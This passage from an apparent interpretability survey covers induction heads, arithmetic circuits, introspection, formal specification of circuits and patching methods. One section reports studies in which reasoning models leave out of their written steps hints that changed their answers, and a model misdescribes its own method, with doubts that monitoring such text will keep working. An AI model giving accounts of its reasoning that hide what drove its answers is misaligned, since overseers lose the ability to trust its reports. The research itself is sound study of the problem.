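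Emergent misalignment comes last because even its central term, "misaligned," is informal. Betley's team counts an answer as misaligned when another language model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf's margin replaces that model's scores with a formula, but it requires deciding in advance which answers count as bad.

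## Unanswered questions about how a trained model computes its answers

Other open questions concern how a model gets from a prompt to an answer once its weights are fixed. Researchers have studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, how they add numbers, whether their written reasoning reflects what produces the answer, and whether they have usable access to their own internal states.

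### Learning a task from the prompt

A decent language model will continue the prompt `sea: mer, dog: chien, house:` with "maison". Its weights haven't changed, so the examples can only have worked by changing its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The induction head is the mechanism researchers understand best, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the prototypical circuit. Suppose the prompt is `K 7 M 2 K`. A head in an early layer copies each token's identity one place to the right, so the column for 7 also records that K came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses the current token K as its query and these records as its keys. The query matches the key at 7, so the head copies 7 into the last column and raises the logit for 7. This works whatever K and 7 mean, even on sequences that never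 occurred in training.

If the matching position has a score of 5 and the other four have 0, the softmax gives the match a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97%. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with a single match, the same scores give it only 13%. A claim that the head always copies the right token therefore needs a maximum prompt length.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued that this circuit might account for most in-context learning. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap grew abruptly early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't build the two-step circuit, showed no such jump.

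But "maison" doesn't occur anywhere in the translation prompt, so there is nothing to copy. Olsson's team suggested that some heads match and copy by meaning, which is a much vaguer claim. Exact copying also can't explain how small transformers learn regression from their prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that one layer of attention without the softmax can take examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$ and return

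$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This is exactly the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, with learning rate $\eta$. If the examples are $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the formula gives 6 for an input of 3, even though 6 doesn't appear in the prompt. But these transformers were trained only on regression, so they show what attention can do without establishing that a chatbot does the same.

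In ordinary language models, the examples in a prompt probably sometimes teach a new task and sometimes only identify one that the model learned in pretraining. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of classification tasks, which suggests that the examples identify a task the model already knows. Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels and found that large models followed the flipped labels much more than small ones did, which suggests that the large models learned the task from the examples.

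Todd and colleagues (2024) found that, besides induction heads, a few attention heads carry a compact vector that represents the task itself. Adding the vector for "give the antonym" to an unrelated prompt makes the model produce antonyms. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed each kind of head from 12 language models and found that performance on example-based tasks depended mainly on the heads that carry task vectors, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had started training as induction heads. Another explanation for the timing that Olsson's team observed is therefore that induction heads are an early stage of the mechanism that models later rely on most. Researchers could test between the two explanations by removing each kind of head on tasks with labels invented for the prompt, and scoring only the answers that a model cannot copy.

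### How models add

Researchers have published several accounts of how models do addition, and at first sight the accounts conflict, even though addition looks like an easier case because everyone agrees on the right answer.

The Fourier account began with a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113. It places a number $n$ on circles at angles $\theta_n = 2\pi n/T$, for several periods $T$, and adds by rotating, with the help of identities such as

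$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, the number 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of both 4 and 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found similar structures in ordinary language models and argued that these models also add numbers by adding angles. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand in a certain range, and raises the logits of answers that fit it.

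In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating halfway round the circle on which it represents months. When Feucht's team copied the activations that hold the result into a prompt of the form `a+b=`, the model wrote 14. The correct sum was sometimes present even when the model gave the wrong month. For example, the model failed to name the month twenty months after October, but the same kind of copying revealed the correct total of 30. Across the month questions the model got wrong, 63% of these interventions produced the correct total.

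The model computes the sum in the MLP at layer 18 and represents it on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in this MLP, about 0.2% of its total, that write to these circles. With operands from 1 to 100, setting the 28 neurons to zero cut the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting every other neuron in the MLP to zero cut accuracy only to 86%, mostly because of errors on pairs of large numbers. The team suspects that it missed some neurons with long periods.

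The six periods alone cannot determine a sum. They all divide 100, so 14 and 114, which are both possible sums in this task, have the same position on every circle. Feucht's team observed this ambiguity when copying the result for "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. They suggest this happens because the model never needs a hundreds digit for months. For ordinary addition, the model must get the hundreds digit from somewhere else, and a complete explanation would have to include that source.

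These findings go a long way towards reconciling the clock and heuristic accounts. On the questions about hours, for example, one of the 28 neurons combines tests for whether the starting hour is a multiple of five and whether the offset is one more than a multiple of five. On its own, that is a heuristic. But the neurons with period 5 each add an arrow to the same plane, and in the examples that Feucht's team plotted, the arrows sum to one that points at the right answer. The two accounts can therefore describe the same computation at different scales, but they still predict different errors. If the neurons implement a rotation, the summed arrow should be about equally accurate for every pair of operands, whereas a loose collection of heuristics should make it inaccurate for some groups of pairs, where few neurons fire.

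Other disagreements come from studying different tasks. Llama-3 has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it produces all the digits of a sum at once. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses this to study three-digit sums in the older Llama-3-8B, which gets about 99% of them right. The paper reports digit directions related by rotations. A model that writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, must work out a carry before writing the digits that cause it.

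*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes addition column by column, for any number of operands. If $r_p$ is the sum of the digits in column $p$ and $c_p$ is the carry into it, the correct digit is

$$s_p \equiv r_p + c_p \pmod{10}$$

For 47 + 38 + 26, the units add up to 21, so the answer ends in 1 and the carry is 2. The tens add up to 9, and the carry makes 11, so the total is 111. The paper assumes that the model has its own internal versions of the column sum $r_p$ and the carry $c_p$, which may differ from the true ones. A wrong digit could then come from an error in either, and changing one of the two inside the model should show which. This is consistent with the results on Llama-3.1-8B, but Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not hold for other models.

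### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Models can add correctly and still misdescribe how they did it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

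Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and developers would like to monitor those steps for signs of trouble. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the steps include what influenced the answer. They put hints about the answer into questions. Where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

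Without using hints, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both, each time with a plausible argument. By this test, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%.

The same Claude model appears unfaithful about three times in four or once in 2,500, depending on the test. The first test counts only answers that a hint had changed, while the second counts all pairs of questions and detects only reasoning biased enough to produce a contradiction. Neither measures how often the model's reasoning is unfaithful in general, and such a rate may not exist without a fixed set of prompts.

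The low rates at which models mention hints have at least two possible explanations. The model may reach its answer without using the written steps and produce them as a justification, or it may use the steps but leave out one of the influences on them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

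*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Gurnee's team suppressed part of the activations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for intermediate results, then tested it on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written steps can partly replace the suppressed activations, but it doesn't show that the text includes every step of the computation. In another experiment, the team told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the activations contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither appeared in the output.

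Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that models rely more on written steps as tasks get harder. A single run through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so on the hardest tasks a model has a strong incentive to write down intermediate results. He also expects larger models to fit more steps into one run, and doubts that monitoring the text will work forever. Researchers could test his view by gradually lengthening a problem and changing one written intermediate result at each length. If he is right, the answer should start to follow the changed text at about the length where the model can no longer solve the problem without writing.

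### Whether a model can use its own internal states

A model's report of what it is "thinking about" may come from the relevant activations or from what people usually say in such conversations. To tell which, an experimenter has to control the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

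Gurnee and colleagues looked for the activations from which such reports come. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final layer at the same and later positions. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

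Applying the model's usual last step to $J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say at some point. Each word has its own direction in every layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

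The team then replaced one word's direction in the activation with another's, leaving the rest unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

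Gurnee's team tested whether these directions have a special role in the model's reports by asking it to think of an item in a category and then name it. They split the vector for each whole concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. When they swapped the first part for another item's, that item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, although the part carried only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder had this effect in only 5% of trials.

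Gurnee's team compares these directions to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. In their experiments, a model could use information that wasn't in this workspace. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines at about the right length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65, but it didn't change where the model broke its lines. A model can therefore report a value correctly while a separate copy of that value drives its behaviour. Something similar could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku adds correctly but describes its method wrongly.

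Heavily suppressing this workspace reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions to near zero and badly hurt translation and summarization, but it barely affected multiple-choice exams. Anthropic's summary, which says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the workspace, is broader than the paper's results. In a test of 16 functions, such as a country's capital or the month after a given month, the swaps produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked especially badly for number words, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace or because its representation of them doesn't line up with single words. If Claude stores numbers on circles as Llama does, the second explanation seems more likely.

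Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the result a landmark but point to missing features (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Brains sustain the contents of the workspace through recurrent activity, which the model largely lacks, and people hold perhaps three or four items in working memory, compared with the model's 25 words. Later analyses suggest that those 25 words express only about six coherent ideas, which narrows the gap. Butlin and three co-authors, who study AI consciousness, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

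Nanda is more interested in whether the model has a working memory at all, and he is convinced it does. He replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He also tested a simpler explanation, in which the model never takes a middle step. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital" and arrive at Paris directly. In that case, changing "France" and changing "Paris" should work equally well at the same depth. In Claude, changing the middle step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than changing the answer, which counts against the simpler explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts, Nanda found that the two changes worked about equally well.

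The evidence for introspection is weaker than the evidence for a working memory. The lens finds directions that make the model output particular words, so it isn't surprising that adding the direction for "lightning" can make the model report lightning. Gurnee's team did show that the model outputs the word only when asked about its thoughts and not elsewhere in its reply. A harder test would be to ask the model how strong the injection was, or which sentence of the prompt contained it, because pushing the model towards the word "lightning" wouldn't help it answer either question.

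### Which questions allow a claim about every input

For induction, let $D_n$ be the set of sequences of at most $n$ tokens whose last token occurs exactly once before. Let $s(x)$ be the token that followed that earlier occurrence, and $\ell_t(x)$ the logit of token $t$. The claim is

$$\forall x \in D_n:\; \arg\max_t\, \ell_t(x) = s(x)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $D_5$ already has more than $10^{18}$ members, too many to test, so the claim needs a proof. The claim is reasonable for a small model or an isolated circuit, but a full language model will violate it whenever ordinary grammar favours another token. In-context learning as a whole has no such formula, because Olsson's measure of it is a difference between two average losses.

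There are only 10,000 addition prompts with operands from 1 to 100, so a computer can run them all. Llama's accuracy is 95%, so the claim that it always adds correctly is false. The explanation of how it adds can still be stated as a claim about every input. On the circle with period $T$, neighbouring answers are $360/T$ degrees apart, so the claim would be that the neurons' summed arrow always lies within $180/T$ degrees of the correct direction. For period 5, that allows an error of 36°.

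Only part of the question about written reasoning can be stated this way. Suppose a prompt contains the line "a + b = s" and then asks for s times c. One can ask whether the answer equals the written s times c for every choice of numbers in a range, even when s is wrong. This tests whether the model uses the written step. Whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer cannot be stated this way, because someone has to judge what counts as a mention, and the published results are all frequencies over chosen prompts.

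Introspection has also been measured only on average so far. A stricter test could require a correct report for every combination of concept and prompt on a fixed list, but current models fail on many combinations. In the Jacobian lens, $J_\ell$ describes an activation's average effect across a thousand prompts and doesn't bound its effect in any one of them.

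## Choosing a model to study and stating a claim that can be checked

To prove that a claim holds for every input, a researcher needs to choose a specific set of weights and state the claim precisely enough that it could be shown false. A tiny model is easy to prove things about, but it may behave unlike any model people use. A loosely worded claim can be true for reasons unrelated to the behaviour the researcher wants to understand.

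### What each kind of model allows

The memory figures below assume two bytes per weight.

| Model | Memory | What a university group can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, about 8,000 parameters | 16 kB | Retrain it at will and run every input | Study ordinary language |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | 0.25 GB | Retrain it and change its components | Study abilities that need a larger model |
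| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | Read and edit weights and activations | See the training data |
| Pythia-12B | 24 GB | Also inspect training data and checkpoints | Study the strongest models' abilities |
| Closed frontier model | Not available | Send prompts and record answers | See weights or activations |

Somani's toy model has a vocabulary of 32 tokens and only 128 possible inputs for each of its two tasks, so a laptop can run them all. Retraining such a model takes almost no compute, which makes it easy to test whether a result depends on the random starting weights. When Somani retrained a toy model with the same intended architecture, a robustness check that had earlier produced a proof this time returned "unknown".

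GPT-2-sized models can handle ordinary text and are still small enough for one person to work with. Somani, an independent researcher, trained several versions of GPT-2 small with different components. Adapting one of them to work without normalization took 5,000 steps and about 1.3 billion tokens. The time a proof takes depends heavily on how one encodes the circuit. Somani's older encoding took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. At that rate, his 1,280 prompts would take more than a week. When he simplified the circuit separately for each prompt, the whole set took 67 seconds.

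Llama-3.1-8B runs on one good graphics processor, but training all of its weights with the usual optimizer takes roughly eight times as much memory. Its developer, Meta, has not released the training data, so the model is better suited to studying how it computes an answer than why it learned to do so. Researchers can study the second question with Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, or OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, because both come with their training data and checkpoints from throughout training. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can vary the size while holding the data fixed.

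It is hard to predict which findings will carry over to larger models. Somani's toy model matched square and curly brackets with a circuit of six edges, but in his GPT-2-sized model, the only circuit that made no errors on fresh prompts kept all 144 attention heads. By contrast, Gao's team used a specially trained model to predict errors on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability also made them. In the 2024 slides *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, Telgarsky treats the exact effect of model size on what networks represent and how they train and generalize as an open problem. Until someone solves it, researchers can treat a theorem about a toy model only as a hypothesis about larger models.

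Hardware becomes the main obstacle for larger open models, since 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared machines and lets outside researchers read and edit their activations remotely. This remote access is enough to find a mechanism and test it. A proof requires the weights, but often only those of the component being studied, which anyone can download. Shared machines may also help universities keep researchers, since Telgarsky lists access to graphics processors among the reasons academics leave for industry.

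For quote closing, it makes sense to start with a toy model, where the claim and the proof are easy to debug, and then move to a GPT-2-sized model. Measuring the same behaviour across the Pythia sizes would show whether the mechanism is worth pursuing in larger models.

### Turning a sentence into a specification

In the first section, "the model closes quotes correctly" became a formula: for every prompt $x$ in the domain $D$, the mark with the highest logit, $d_T(F,x)$, equals the reference program's answer, $P(x)$. Someone has to choose each part of this formula.

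For his GPT-2-sized model, Somani fixed a list of 1,280 different prompts, half with each kind of quote. He published a hash of the list, a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a prompt. An earlier list of 128 rows contained only 16 templates, each repeated eight times. Somani also kept a counterexample from outside the final list, an artificial input of at most three tokens. The claim is true for the 1,280 prompts but would be false if $D$ included that input.

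The candidate tokens $T$ matter just as much, since a model that ranks a comma above either quote mark can pass only if $T$ excludes the comma. Tokenizers complicate the choice of $T$. For example, GPT-2's has a single token for a double quote followed by a closing bracket, so a model can close a string correctly without outputting either mark in $T$.

Claims about a circuit also need a rule for removing the rest of the network. Let $E$ be the set of edges that the researcher keeps, and let $C_E$ be what remains of the model when every other edge contributes zero. Somani defines four properties of such a circuit:

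| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | $\forall x \in D:\; d_T(C_E,x) = P(x)$ |
| Invariance | $\forall (x,x') \in R:\; d_T(C_E,x) = d_T(C_E,x')$ |
| Edge necessity | $\forall e \in E\;\exists x \in D:\; d_T(C_E,x) \ne d_T(C_{E\setminus\{e\}},x)$ |
| Robustness | $\forall x \in D,\;\forall \eta:\; \lVert\eta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \Rightarrow G_T(r_E(x)+\eta) = G_T(r_E(x))$ |

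Functional equivalence compares the circuit with the reference program, not with the full model $M$, so a search for a circuit that gives right answers may find one that $M$ doesn't rely on. A faithful circuit also has to satisfy $d_T(C_E,x) = d_T(M,x)$ for every $x$ in $D$, but this shows only that the circuit and $M$ make the same decisions on $D$.

Invariance means that an irrelevant change to the prompt doesn't change the answer. The relation $R$, a set of pairs of prompts from $D$, specifies which changes count as irrelevant. It might contain every pair with the same opening mark. If functional equivalence holds and $P$ depends only on the opening mark, invariance follows, so proving it separately adds no evidence. Invariance can fail on a different domain, such as one containing both `print("its` and `print("it's`, if a head attends equally to every quotation mark. In the second prompt,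 the apostrophe's negative value cancels the opening mark's positive one, and the answer may change.

Edge necessity requires that for each edge in the circuit, there is at least one prompt where removing that edge changes the answer. Whether an edge passes can depend on how it is removed. Suppose the double quote's logit exceeds the single quote's by $s + e - 4$, where $s$ is 1 for double-quoted prompts and −1 for single-quoted ones, and one edge always supplies $e = 4$. Setting that edge to zero makes the circuit choose a single quote every time, so the edge counts as necessary. But replacing $e$ with its average over $D$ changes nothing, so under that definition the edge is unnecessary. An edge can therefore pass under zero ablation even if it carries no information about the prompt.

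Adding prompts to the domain can make functional equivalence false, while removing prompts can make necessity false. In Somani's quote circuit, removing any edge changes the answer for all 640 prompts with one type of quote and for none of the other prompts, so necessity would fail on a domain that contained only the other prompts.

Robustness involves a tolerance $\epsilon$. Here $r_E(x)$ is the circuit's final residual vector, $G_T$ turns that vector into a choice of token, and $\eta$ is a disturbance that changes each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$. In a model without a final normalization step, each logit is a linear function of the residual vector, $\ell_t(r) = u_t \cdot r + b_t$. If $y$ is the chosen token and $t$ a competitor, the worst disturbance shrinks the gap between their logits by $\epsilon\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$, where the norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates.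 The decision is therefore robust exactly when

$$\ell_y(r_E(x)) - \ell_t(r_E(x)) > \epsilon\,\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1 \quad\text{for every } t \ne y$$

If $u_y - u_t = (2, -1, 1)$ and the gap is 0.06, the decision is safe for any $\epsilon$ below 0.015. The limit for the least robust prompt in Somani's verified circuit is almost the same, 0.01515, so his robustness claim is true at the $\epsilon = 0.01$ he chose but would be false at 0.02. The claim is about the last vector in the circuit and doesn't cover changes to the words in the prompt.

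### Every input, an average or a pair

Functional equivalence must hold on every input, so a single prompt can refute it, whereas accuracy is an average that can be estimated by sampling. If 1,280 randomly drawn prompts produce no errors, the error rate is below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. In a domain of a billion prompts, that bound still allows more than two million failures.

An invariance claim compares a model's answers on pairs of inputs, and formal-methods researchers call such claims hyperproperties. A counterexample consists of two prompts, and neither answer has to be wrong by itself. The claim can also be stated without knowing the right answer. For example, one can require a model to give the same decision to two loan applicants who differ only in name, without a reference program for who deserves a loan.

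A researcher can check a claim about a short list of prompts by running them all, and Somani acknowledges that this is enough to compare decisions on 1,280 prompts. Claims such as robustness need a proof, because even a single prompt has infinitely many disturbances $\eta$.

### Exact numbers and the program that runs

Computers store weights and activations as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A program that computes a logit gap as (256 + 1) − 256 therefore gets 0 instead of the exact answer, 1. Adding the same numbers in a different order, as 1 + (256 − 256), gives 1. So a proof over real numbers could show that the double quote has the higher logit while the running program computes a tie.

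*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that conclusions based on treating floating-point numbers as reals are "completely irrelevant". That goes too far for a fixed list of prompts. If rounding moves each logit by at most $\delta$, it can't change a decision where the logits being compared differ by more than $2\delta$. Somani found that the logits of his exact circuit and those of the running program differed by at most about $1.1\times10^{-8}$.

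But that figure is a measurement, and on a domain too large to run in full, the researcher needs a proven bound on the rounding error. The bound also has to hold for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers, since the order can change with the machine or with how many prompts it processes at once. Somani ran into a milder form of this problem when two algebraically identical versions of his model seemed to disagree substantially because of bfloat16 rounding. At higher precision, their logits differed by at most about 0.00007.

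### Whether anyone can specify "causes no harm"

Quote closing is easy to specify because a person can write the right answer as a short program. *Formal methods + AI*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, points out that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write such a program. For example, we would like an image classifier never to mistake a stop sign for a tree, but nobody can specify what relation between pixel values makes a picture a stop sign.

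The dispute is sharpest over *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes combining a world model that describes what an AI system's outputs would do, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

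Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that we can't write the specification in the cases that matter most. One example is a machine that synthesizes DNA and must never produce anything harmful. A sequence could do harm as the genome of a new virus, or if someone inserts it into a human cell. In Dickson's view, predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation may be even harder to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and nothing in the picture itself would reveal the harm.

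Harm can be hard to specify even when both sides are software. A commenter on Dickson's post accepts that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asks how one would specify that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every way that outside systems can fail.

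Supporters reply that these critics demand too much of a specification. Martinez-Suñe, responding to Dickson, says the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since the specification can contain probabilities. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model that only gives an upper limit of 50 degrees for the temperature is enough to prove that a machine won't overheat, as long as the limit is correct. Ammann also proposes specifying which states a system must avoid in a particular setting, instead of defining harm in general. One version pairs a powerful controller with a simple backup. The verifier then only has to show that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover, which is easier than showing that everything the powerful controller does is safe.

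For viruses, Ammann suggests replacing "harms a person" with a narrower test. It would check, for every protein that a virus encodes and every protein on the surface of human cells, whether the pair could help the virus enter a cell. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but she accepts false alarms in exchange for a guarantee. It is much more practical than simulating a body, but it leaves out some of the harm that motivated it, such as Dickson's other case, in which someone inserts the DNA into a cell directly.

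The two sides disagree less about chatbots than the titles of their essays suggest. Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots "seems intractable", because natural language is too open a domain. She expects better results with electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that science already describes well. A commenter on her post finds this hard to reconcile with her aim of containing AI systems that can exploit human psychology, and asks how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation. Limiting what a system can output, as she proposes, might reduce the danger, but it doesn't define exploitation.

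In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young makes the stronger claim that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. One of his arguments is that simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. That alone is not a strong reason to give up, because the basic problem that SMT solvers build on is also NP-complete, and engineers solve large instances of it every day.

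The critics are right about "causes no harm" as a general property, and nobody in this exchange offers a formula for it. But their arguments about the physical world don't apply to a claim about a circuit, because its inputs are tokens and someone can write a reference program for it. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size does apply. He considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for today's verification tools, which is a good reason to make claims about single components. Partial specifications are often possible. Galois describes checking neural networks for diabetes care against known facts of physiology, which doesn't require a complete theory of the human body.

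### Whether people can read a specification

Ammann considers it an advantage that different people can inspect an explicit specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this well. They showed 62 people the rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked them whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time.

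A simplified specification of this kind might be

$$G_{[0,20]}(\text{distance to opponent} > 1)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,20]}(\text{robot at flag})$$

$G$ means "always" and $F$ means "at some point", both within the first 20 steps. The rules require the robot to stay away from its opponent and reach the flag, but not to bring the flag home. Many plans that follow these rules win the game, but some don't, so the specification is invalid.

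Each participant judged 30 specifications and chose between three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the rules, or invalid because a plan could satisfy them and still lose. The average score was 45%. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan instead of checking that every plan satisfying the rules would win.

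Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who reported it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu's team also found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, but no paper had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

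The experiment was limited because the game was new to everyone and people who work in formal methods don't usually check specifications by hand. Siu's team doesn't claim that the score predicts how well real operators would do. But Siu told Foy (2023), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, that the specifications were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a standard teaching method.

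Siu's team proposes showing people example runs next to each specification and asking them which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a given one is. Examples would also help with quote closing. Along with the formula, a researcher can publish some prompts that $D$ includes and some that it excludes, and can test the specification on deliberately wrong circuits. For example, a circuit that always outputs a double quote satisfies invariance on any domain, and it also satisfies functional equivalence if every prompt in $D$ opens with a double quote.

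## Finding the mechanism and testing the explanation

A specification defines which answers are correct, but not how the model arrives at them. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit and then try to disprove their own explanation of it. They do this mostly by patching, which means overwriting activations.

### From contrasting prompts to a circuit

The best-known example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given a prompt such as "Anna and Tom waited at the station, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Wang's team compared the logits of the two names over 100,000 prompts. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

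They first wrote contrasting prompts, which had the same wording but three different names. With no name repeated, nothing in the sentence shows which one should come next. They could then run the model on an original prompt, overwrite one attention head's output with its value from the contrasting prompt, and measure how far the gap fell. A common way to score such a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{original}} - \text{gap}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{original}} - \text{gap}_{\text{contrast}}}$$

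If the gap is 3.5 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and patching a head lowers the original gap to 2.8, the head's effect is 20%. Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying a head's output from the original run into the contrasting one. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, replacing one head's output in the original run changes nothing, but copying one head's output into the contrasting run brings the behaviour back.

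Wang's team worked backwards from the output, keeping the heads that affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. This left 26 of the model's 144 heads. When they replaced everything else with its average over contrasting prompts, the gap was still about 3.10, or 87% of its original size.

Next they labeled the heads by function. Early heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Middle heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "Tom". Three late heads, the "name movers", attend to the remaining name and copy it. To check that the name movers copy names, the team fed names through these heads' weights alone and examined the output tokens. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

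A good label should also predict the result of an experiment that nobody used to find the circuit. If the name movers do the copying, removing all three should ruin the model's performance, but the gap fell by only 5% because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. Eight of the 26 heads in the final circuit are such backups. The original explanation was right about what the name movers do, but it would have misled anyone trying to switch the behaviour off.

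### Attribution graphs

Patching components one at a time is practical for 144 heads but not for millions of features. Lindsey and colleagues used a faster method, attribution graphs, to develop their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

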